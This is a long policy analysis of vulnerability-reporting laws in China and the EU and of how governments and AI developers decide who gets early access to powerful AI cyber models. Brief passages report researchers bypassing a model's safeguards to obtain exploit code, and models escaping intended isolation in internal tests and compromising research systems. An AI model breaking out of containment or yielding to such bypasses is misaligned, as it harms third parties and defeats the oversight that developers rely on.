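Under the American equities process, the government decides what to do with flaws it has found or bought, and companies report flaws to Gold Eagle voluntarily. Chinese and European Union laws require companies to report certain flaws to the state. Under both laws, governments get first notice of flaws but not first use of any AI model, so the effects of first notice can be examined separately.

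### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, police ministry and internet regulator issued the country's rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, explain that a company providing a hardware or software product must report any flaw in it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. The company must also fix the flaw promptly, warn the supplier if the flaw is in a bought-in component, and tell customers how to protect themselves. A company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 at 2021 exchange rates. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that a later amendment to the country's main cybersecurity law raised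 the maximum fine for some offences.

Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they first assess the danger with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication. They may not exaggerate a flaw or release tools made specifically for attacks. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish flaws. They may not tell any foreign organisation about an unpublished flaw except the product's maker.

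Accounts differ on whether researchers must report flaws to the state themselves. Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), also said that researchers must submit everything they find. In Duan and Xie's summary, however, the rules only encourage people to report flaws in other companies' products. The rules suggest four databases for these reports, one of which belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

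In practice this legal difference may not matter much. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the maker, who then has two days to tell the industry ministry. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the result "near total collection" of the flaws discovered in China.

Alibaba Cloud's case suggests that the authorities expect more than the rules say. Its staff found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. In December 2021 Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw to them, according to a ZDNet article cited by Cary and Del Rosso. Cary and Del Rosso infer that companies apparently must also report flaws in other people's code. But suspending a partnership is not among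 the penalties Duan and Xie list, so the regulators may have been enforcing the partnership's terms instead. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that telling only the maintainer was risky.

### Where the reports go

Cary and Del Rosso used public documents to trace what happens to a report. The industry ministry must share it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC shares its own database with selected organisations so that they can protect their customers. The recipients include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso link to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. A centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence also has access.

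The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws through its own database, independently of the 2021 rules. In 2023 the database had 151 member companies, each with a yearly quota. A company in the top tier has to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso add up the minimum requirements for all the companies and get 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Outsiders do not know how many flaws the companies actually submit.

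Older evidence suggests that the ministry misused this database. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's historical records then disappeared from its website. The system was voluntary at the time, so this is evidence of the ministry's habits, not of the effects of the 2021 rules.

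After the rules took effect, Chinese authorities published far fewer flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC's database listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suggest that the centre may have been waiting for patches. They also argue that the ministry probably was not passing reports on to the makers, because patches would have appeared if it had been. One foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received no reports in return, while reports from China about its products fell sharply. This account comes from a single anonymous company, and slow repairs or less research could also explain part of the drop in published flaws.

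### Whether Chinese hackers used more zero-days

Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the new rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this to mean that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso also think the increase suggests that attackers are using the reported flaws, but they warn that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

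An increase right after the rules took effect fits this explanation, but it also fits others. Since 2017 the police ministry had barred Chinese specialists from foreign hacking contests, and China had set up its own, which kept knowledge of more flaws in the country. Microsoft may also have become better at noticing zero-days. The fall in reports to foreign makers had more than one cause too. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), a statistical study of how law affects the supply of flaw reports, found that reports from certain firms had already dropped after the United States put those firms on a trade blacklist.

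The documents show that companies must report unpatched flaws and that an intelligence office can get at least some of them, but not that anyone has used a reported flaw in an attack. Cary and Del Rosso do not trace any flaw from the ministry's platform to a victim. They argue that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent not to use such access, which is a plausible inference about motive. The USCC report goes further and states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says only that the rules, together with contests and contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

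Stronger evidence would be a case in which a product's maker reported a flaw on a known date and a Chinese state group began exploiting it soon afterwards, before the patch. Foreign companies that comply with the rules know when they filed their reports, so they could look for such cases.

### The European duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to a network, from baby monitors to computer programs. Most of the Act will apply from December 2027, but the reporting rules in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. These rules cover products already on sale and apply to any maker that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

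A maker has to report two kinds of event: severe incidents, such as an attacker taking over the maker's update channel, and actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) points out that makers do not have to report a zero-day with no sign of such use.

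The deadlines run from the moment the maker is reasonably certain, after a quick initial check, that exploitation has occurred:

1. Within 24 hours, the maker sends an early warning that names the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information about the product, a first assessment and any steps that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report.

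The maker must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026), so officials do not have the information to themselves for long.

Makers file reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to one national response team, usually in the country where the maker has its main EU establishment. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the team may delay forwarding on "justified cybersecurity-related grounds", particularly if the maker asks for a delay because the information is sensitive (Article 16, reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

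In rarer cases ENISA also gets only partial information at first. For this to happen, the maker must indicate that attackers have used the flaw in only one member state, or that spreading the details would harm that state's essential interests or create an imminent high risk. The wording on essential interests is broad enough that a government might use it to protect an intelligence operation.

### The 2023 open letter

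In October 2023 dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against an earlier draft of the reporting duty. They objected that makers would have to report exploited flaws within 24 hours, usually before a patch existed. They warned that many government bodies would share a constantly updated list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could use for spying and outsiders could steal. They also feared that the duty would disrupt cooperation between makers and researchers. They asked legislators to ban any use of the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to let makers delay reporting until 72 hours after a remedy was public.

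The final law kept the 24-hour deadline and did not include the ban. It did explain in more detail when officials can hold a report back, and it limited the reporting duty to exploitation by malicious actors, so a researcher's good-faith testing does not trigger a report. Reports now go through national teams, whereas the original proposal sent them to ENISA first. That change did not originate with the letter, because the member states had already proposed it in July 2023.

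Being able to delay forwarding a report matters because each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. A report of a flaw in a product sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had a 1% chance of leaking its reports in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

The objection about spying is weaker for this law than for the Chinese one. At least one attacker already knows of each flaw reported under Article 14, so the main effect of a report is that other victims learn of the flaw. A report could still help an intelligence service that did not know about the flaw, and anyone who stole the reports would learn which unpatched flaws work in practice.

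The evidence so far is mostly about how makers file reports. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the first version of the platform works only through web forms, so companies cannot connect their own systems to it. A maker that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. By the start of December, no data had appeared on how many reports makers had filed or whether the reports had stopped any attacks.

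### How the two laws compare

| | China's 2021 rules | Article 14 of the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Any flaw in the maker's product | Only flaws that attackers are known to be using |
| Deadline | Two days after the maker learns of the flaw | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA |
| Onward sharing | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC, whose partners include a state security office | Response teams where the product is available, with possible delays |
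| Use by the state | No stated ban on offensive use | No stated ban on intelligence use |

The European deadline is shorter, but the Chinese state usually learns of a flaw much earlier. If a researcher reports a flaw and the maker takes 90 days to patch it, the Chinese ministry can have the details for 88 of those days. European officials may never hear of it, because most flaws are never exploited.

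Microsoft, with 4,000 fixes in 2026 and 26 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, would have to file thousands of reports under a rule like China's but a few dozen at most under one like the EU's. This comparison is rough because CISA applies its own test of exploitation and some fixes are for products that a given country may not use.

### What the laws mean for AI developers

The European duty hardly affects an AI developer whose model finds flaws in other people's software, because the developer does not make that software and a flaw that only a model has found has not been exploited. The Act also provides for voluntary reports, which a developer could use for such flaws. ENISA said before the launch, in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, that anyone could submit voluntary reports from September, but Help Net Security reports that this feature has been postponed to a later phase.

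The Chinese rules can affect a developer with no business in China. If an American company reports a flaw to a maker that sells products there, the maker has two days to file it with the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on the membership list for the ministry's industrial database. Embargoes create a similar problem when a flaw in a shared component such as EDK II affects many companies. If one of them is subject to the Chinese rules, the ministry may learn of the flaw long before the others have a patch ready, but leaving that company out would delay protection for its customers. The finder can reduce the danger by sending a tested patch with the report, which shortens the time in which the flaw can be exploited.

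A Chinese developer has less freedom. If Z.ai's model found a thousand flaws in foreign software, the company could tell each maker, but the rules would bar it from giving unpublished details to a foreign clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle. The law would probably encourage rather than require Z.ai to report the flaws to the state, but its managers might feel obliged to do so after what happened to Alibaba Cloud.

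### Whether first notice helps defenders

Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy the Chinese system. They argue that the government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks, so it could do little with early reports. They cite Mandiant figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 vendors took only about nine days to patch a reported flaw, which left officials almost no time to act.

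That second reason has weakened now that many reported flaws go unpatched for months, because officials would have time to warn operators or suggest ways to protect equipment. The delay also makes it more dangerous for a government to store unpatched flaws, though it could reduce the danger by collecting only those that operators can guard against without a patch.

If a report shows how an attack would work, security companies can write rules that detect it on their customers' networks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso think the Chinese platform could provide this benefit if security companies can read all the reports, but they could not confirm that the companies have this access. Microsoft already gives security companies advance details of important flaws under a voluntary programme, so a government can get some of the same protection without a reporting law.

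Telling the state first is most useful when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Suppose a manufacturer learns that someone is breaking into its water-pump controllers through a previously unknown flaw. If a government response team is told within a day, it can advise water companies to disconnect the controllers from the internet, without needing an AI model. But reporting laws only cover flaws that somebody has already found, so the state can't warn water companies if nobody has searched the controller's software and no attack has been noticed.

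## Who gains power when the state controls access

A say over who may use a new AI model gives a government a favour to grant or withhold, whereas a reporting law gives it only information about flaws. Critics of "governments first" worry about how officials would use that power. Some expect them to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Others expect a voluntary review to become a licensing requirement, or agencies to use defensive tools against people at home. But if officials have no say, someone else decides who gets access, and in the spring of 2026 that was mostly Anthropic and OpenAI.

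### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

Under Executive Order 14409, developers and officials choose "trusted partners", but the clause sets no criteria for ranking applicants, does not require the list to be published and gives companies that officials reject no right of appeal. Law firms differ in how they describe the selection. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the partners "government-selected", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes developers selecting them in collaboration with the government. The framework that the agencies finished in August may settle this, but it has not been published.

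A place on the list could be very valuable. Suppose one of two rival hospital software suppliers gets an AI model 60 days after the other. In the earlier calculation for a 150-day head start, about 5% of the first supplier's systems are still unprotected when attackers catch up, compared with 20% of the second's. The second supplier's hospitals bear most of the harm, although they had no part in the decision.

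The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* warned that companies wanting early access might need to be on the administration's side. The policy analysts The Register contacted all thought some rule was better than none, though several had concerns. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised companies hoping to become trusted partners to engage carefully with the government.

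No company has publicly shown that officials kept it off the list for political reasons. The closest case is Anthropic's dispute with the administration, which designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after it refused to give the military unrestricted access to its Claude models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Anthropic had insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The designation is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems, but officials used it against an American company in a disagreement over contract terms.

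That makes the fear of punishment reasonable, but it is weaker evidence about early access, because the dispute was over what the military could do with a product it was buying, and it began three months before the Order. The label also didn't shut Anthropic out of this field. The NSA kept working with the company, and Anthropic was among the developers that commented on the draft framework.

The events of May and June are harder to interpret. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, Elly Rostoum wrote that the White House cited security risks in opposing Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more trusted organisations. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June anyway, and later that month the administration's restrictions led it to switch off its two strongest models for all customers. Officials also made OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limit GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations, which makes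 it less likely that they were retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI's restriction was milder, but without published criteria outsiders can't tell whether that was because of what the models could do or how well each company got on with the White House.

A company can challenge a supply-chain label in court because the label is a formal decision, but a company missing from an unpublished list may never learn that officials considered it. Even if it sued, it would have little evidence to show a judge.

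### From a voluntary review to a licence

The day after Trump signed the Order, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned that a later administration could repurpose it. According to Broadband Breakfast, he said the Order rejects an approval process like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires before a medicine can be sold, but creates a framework that could support one. A government could turn the Order's benchmark and threshold into a licensing requirement just by forbidding release until the review was over.

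Section 3(c) of the Order addresses this concern with a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The disclaimer gives developers less protection than it seems to, because it governs only how to read section 3, and a president can revoke or rewrite an executive order without asking Congress. Developers are better protected by the limits on presidential power, since a president generally cannot penalise a company for releasing software unless a law allows it. Castro's scenario would therefore require either a new statute or a determined use of existing powers.

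Export controls are one such power, as Anthropic found in June, and purchasing is another. TechTarget (2026) questioned whether the review would stay voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for contracts. An agency could prefer bidders whose models had gone through the review. A developer that sold nothing to the government could ignore that preference, but the largest American developers all want government customers.

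There is also evidence against a steady move towards licensing. CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024, and nobody has yet needed its permission to release one. The administration cut the review from 90 days to 30 before signing the Order, and the September accord relied on the companies to police themselves. On this record, the larger danger under the present administration is sudden informal pressure on a particular company, as happened to OpenAI in June.

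A licence could even leave officials with less room for favouritism than the current arrangement does. If Congress created one, the law could include public criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal, none of which come with a phone call from the White House. OpenAI itself now wants binding rules of some kind. Its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the organisations and people who use them to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. OpenAI can handle the paperwork more easily than a small competitor can, so its support doesn't show that such rules would be harmless. Still, Castro's warning applies best to a secret, discretionary approval system, and much less to a licence with published rules.

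### Defensive tools used at home

When a model finds a flaw in a phone so that the maker can repair it, the police can use the same flaw to read the phone. Under the Order, the government's early access comes with conditions on "use", but nobody outside the process knows what they are. For now, the known limits come from general law.

In the United States, the main legal limit on government hacking is the Fourth Amendment, which normally requires police to get a judge's warrant before searching a phone or computer. A single warrant can still cover many targets. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for images of child abuse, and identified visitors using an undisclosed flaw in the Tor browser, which conceals its users' locations. One warrant led to searches of more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Mozilla, whose code the Tor browser shares, asked a court for details of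 the flaw so that it could protect its own users, but the judge refused.

Several courts ruled that the judge who issued the Playpen warrant had no power to authorise searches outside her district. A change to the federal rules in December 2016 gave judges that power when a suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location. The civil-liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and American Civil Liberties Union had opposed the change, arguing that it would expand government hacking through a procedural rule when Congress had never debated whether to allow such hacking.

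Cost used to be a second limit. The FBI paid to get into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, and Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. Mythos Preview turned a published Linux flaw into a working exploit for less than $2,000. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a locked phone is much harder, so the comparison exaggerates the fall in price. Still, a police force that could afford one such exploit a year might soon afford dozens, and legal limits would then have to replace the limit that cost used to impose.

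Defensive work can also involve entering private computers. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission but without asking the owners beforehand, had deleted attackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. The operation probably protected the owners, although the FBI did not repair the underlying flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), OpenAI asked in October for views on whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but have lost administrative access to. That limit would exclude other people's computers. But OpenAI also described a possible future in which a scanner constantly checks the whole internet and either alerts a site's owner or patches the system itself. A government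 that ran such a scanner would have an ongoing way into every vulnerable machine it could reach.

Denying agencies first use would not remove this danger. Rostoum notes that the NSA is reportedly using Mythos already and that the CIA is building AI into its main analytic systems. An agency that waits for general release can do the same things a few weeks later. A written limit on what agencies may use the tools for would help, together with records that somebody outside the agency reads. The August framework reportedly requires detailed logs during the 30 days, which would partly meet the need for records if an inspector or a court can see them.

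Inspectors would also need to understand what they were reading. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offered oversight bodies expertise and tools. Inspectors need such help, but OpenAI also sells models to the agencies they inspect. Anthropic instead tried to restrain the military through its contract, and the administration's response suggests that a supplier's terms offer weak protection against a government determined to change them.

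### The companies that choose instead

If officials are left out, power stays with a few AI companies. Rostoum writes that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator" when it set the terms of disclosure and access for Mythos. She thinks AI companies may not have sought this authority, but someone has to exercise it while governments are slow to write rules. The experts on Castro's panel broadly agreed that the companies' private deliberations were not good enough for a matter of national security.

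OpenAI presents its programme as the more democratic one. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Individuals apply by verifying their identity on a website, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. The programme's terms forbid stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

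At the end of April OpenAI opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local bodies. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" and would take some guidance from the White House (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). OpenAI's accompanying plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, because attackers will use whatever is available in the meantime.

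OpenAI's approach let far more people ask for access than the first version of Glasswing did, but OpenAI still ranks them. Its plan gives priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, starts with the financial sector, and expects small hospitals and water companies to get help through intermediaries such as security firms. OpenAI can also reduce a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or remove access if it detects abuse or thinks the risk has grown. The plan describes no independent appeal. OpenAI may also restrict uses that it cannot monitor, so a public agency searching its own code may have to let the company see what it is doing.

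OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved closer together on access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic moved toward wider access in October, when it opened applications beyond Glasswing's members. Their April disagreement over how widely to grant access was probably as much about how dangerous each company thought its current model was as about principle.

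Both positions also suit the companies commercially. A restricted launch makes a model look powerful, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports that critics called Anthropic's Mythos announcement marketing. For OpenAI, wide access brings customers. Its September agreement with the federal government waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves usage prices, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. OpenAI made the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. Agencies that build their work around a cheap product may find it hard to leave when the discount ends. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes another way to reach customers, in which security companies build its models into products that defenders already use.

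Recipients sometimes offer something in exchange for access. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, received the company's most capable models for security work and in return assigned its cybersecurity team to help protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure. This may be sensible, since anyone who stole the models could do enormous harm, but a rural hospital has nothing similar to offer.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. That is ten times the credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing and twice the size of the federal programme that Kertai and Castro proposed. Much of it is discounts on OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company is probably well below $1 billion.

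A company can also lose control of a model it built. OpenAI says in its October blueprint that its models escaped their intended isolation during internal cyber tests and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the full risk. A government holding the same models for a 30-day review could make the same mistake, so the incident is a reason for outside checks on whoever holds them.

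### Wider access and its cost

Wider access would weaken both gatekeepers. The best evidence that it helps defenders comes from public agencies in Europe that use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen. The EU's cybersecurity agency and a partner team reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. These results come from OpenAI's own account. The teams were also experts that the company had vetted, so the results support expanding the list of recipients more than they support releasing a model to everyone.

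Open-weight models limit state control over access the most, because users don't need approval to run them and nobody can revoke their access. A researcher who criticises the government can run one, and so can a small company unknown to AI developers. American defenders who had such models in June could keep working when Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable.

The same freedom protects attackers. On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious attacks were months away from broad availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* attributes the concern to systems that let someone without expertise coordinate an intrusion that used to need a trained team. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand would misuse such a model. A programme with 10,000 vetted users would contain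 ten of them, and the developer could cut them off once it noticed. Nobody could do that with an open model, which would have a thousand such users if a million people downloaded it.

The million would also include far more defenders, but in the first months the backlog of repairs would limit how much they could help. That favours a delay before the most capable models become open, but not a permanent restriction, since comparable open models tend to arrive within a year whatever American developers decide.

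Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that security service providers and cloud companies add defensive AI tools to products their many customers already have. Nobody would then have to judge whether a clinic could be trusted with a tool that builds exploits. Public money can help without giving officials control over access. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment.

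### A public process for choosing

Somebody will still have to choose who gets access to the most dangerous models. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, told the June panel that companies alone should not make decisions with such consequences for the public. He called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" and compared the task with the development of coordinated disclosure in the 1990s. Without such a process, he said, the selection might leave out organisations essential to protecting critical infrastructure. Comcast runs a large network and would probably benefit if more organisations got access, but his argument applies equally to other infrastructure operators, such as water companies.

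OpenAI's October proposal for handling critical flaws uses three criteria to decide who hears of a flaw early: how far an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations would get the same treatment, and the software's maintainers would make the final decision. Governments would be notified at the third of five stages, after the people writing the fix and the affected companies that need time to prepare. The proposal grew out of the response to the PHP flaws, which became known before the patch was out, so it is a starting point more than a proven system. It also doesn't address who may use a model.

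Similar rules could govern access to models. The developer and the government would publish their criteria, give rejected applicants reasons within a few days, and let a reviewer who works for neither of them hear appeals. The reviewer could catch a company that favoured its investors or an official who punished a critic. Publishing recipients' names immediately might show thieves where to look for the model, so the government could first publish the number of recipients in each sector, then release the names after the model's general release.

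## Which governments come first, and what happens to the others

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so in 2026 the US government nearly always got their models first. Allies received them later, on terms that Washington could change. Published criteria and a right of appeal would do little to help a ministry in Nairobi or Warsaw, which has no standing in an American selection process.

### Who got access, and when

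American agencies had access to Mythos Preview under the original, restricted release in April. Foreign agencies generally did not. The main exception was Britain's AISI, which published its test results that month. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that POLITICO had spoken to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

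Governments without access to Mythos could still prepare. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 23 April 2026, advised organisations to patch often, take unnecessary systems off the internet and use AI to check their own code, none of which required Mythos.

The table shows when allied and partner bodies outside the United States gained access, as far as companies, officials and the press have made this public.

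| Body | Model | When |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | April 2026, for testing |
| NATO | Mythos Preview | Reported in early June |
| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed on 10 September |
| India's response team (CERT-In) | A Mythos model | Autumn, in small experiments |
| NATO, and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI's cyber models | By November |
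| Ukraine's digital ministry | OpenAI's Daybreak tool | By November |

The organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in June came from a wider group of countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list that includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight other European countries, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic did not name the members, and many were companies, so a country on the list did not necessarily have a government agency using Mythos.

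Even a reported grant of access could mean little at first. The same list included ENISA, but according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the agency had only an invitation, made after a meeting on 29 May, and the EU still had to set up safeguards. The two sides also had to settle how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. By September, five months after the April announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. It received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because ENISA already had an earlier OpenAI cyber model and had presumably agreed terms with the company.

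NATO is making practical use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or code) a month. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators built and used AI agents in a November exercise with the company's help.

American agencies have kept some advantages. In early December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams on a cloud service reserved for American government work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the service is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on material covered by American arms-export rules.

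### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that blocked most cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

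Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models to a foreigner. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets his department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because foreign customers use such models remotely without ever receiving a copy, which the rules do not normally treat as an export.

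Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass. But if the results are right, the bypass gave foreigners nothing they couldn't already get from a model anyone could download. Officials may have worried more about what a better bypass would let people do with Fable 5.

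The suspension hurt ordinary business more than defence. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning, including those that used it through other firms' cloud services. Security teams lost less, since Fable 5 had refused most of their requests anyway and Anthropic left its older models running. The few Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 lost it after three days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counted the EU among the losers, but the EU lost only an offer of access, since its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had not yet begun to use the model.

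The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the model's licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the letter did not ease the rules for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated with Washington. In late August the company was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", so officials kept some influence over foreign access after the legal controls ended.

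As part of the settlement, Anthropic also promised the American government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for the government's tests and advance copies of reports on attackers. According to Noqta, a Tunisian site, Lutnick warned in his final letter that he could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

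### Whether the home government has a better claim

The home government has advantages that no ally can match. It can inspect the developer's buildings, vet its staff and prosecute anyone who steals the model. If tests show that a model is dangerous, the government can legally stop its release. These are good reasons for the home government to test a model first and to have a say in how the developer guards it.

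They are much weaker reasons for letting its defenders search for flaws first. Whether a water company needs help depends on its equipment and its enemies, and a Polish utility may face more determined attackers than one in Ohio. In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out that attackers can use open-weight models or trick their way into closed ones. An allied country that obeys the rules can therefore lose its best defensive tool while its attackers keep something nearly as good.

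Restricting allies' access to the models may not even help the country that does it. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do, and weakens the cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. Matthew Ferren, who worked on military cyber policy at the Pentagon, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that the restrictions were undermining America's cybersecurity.

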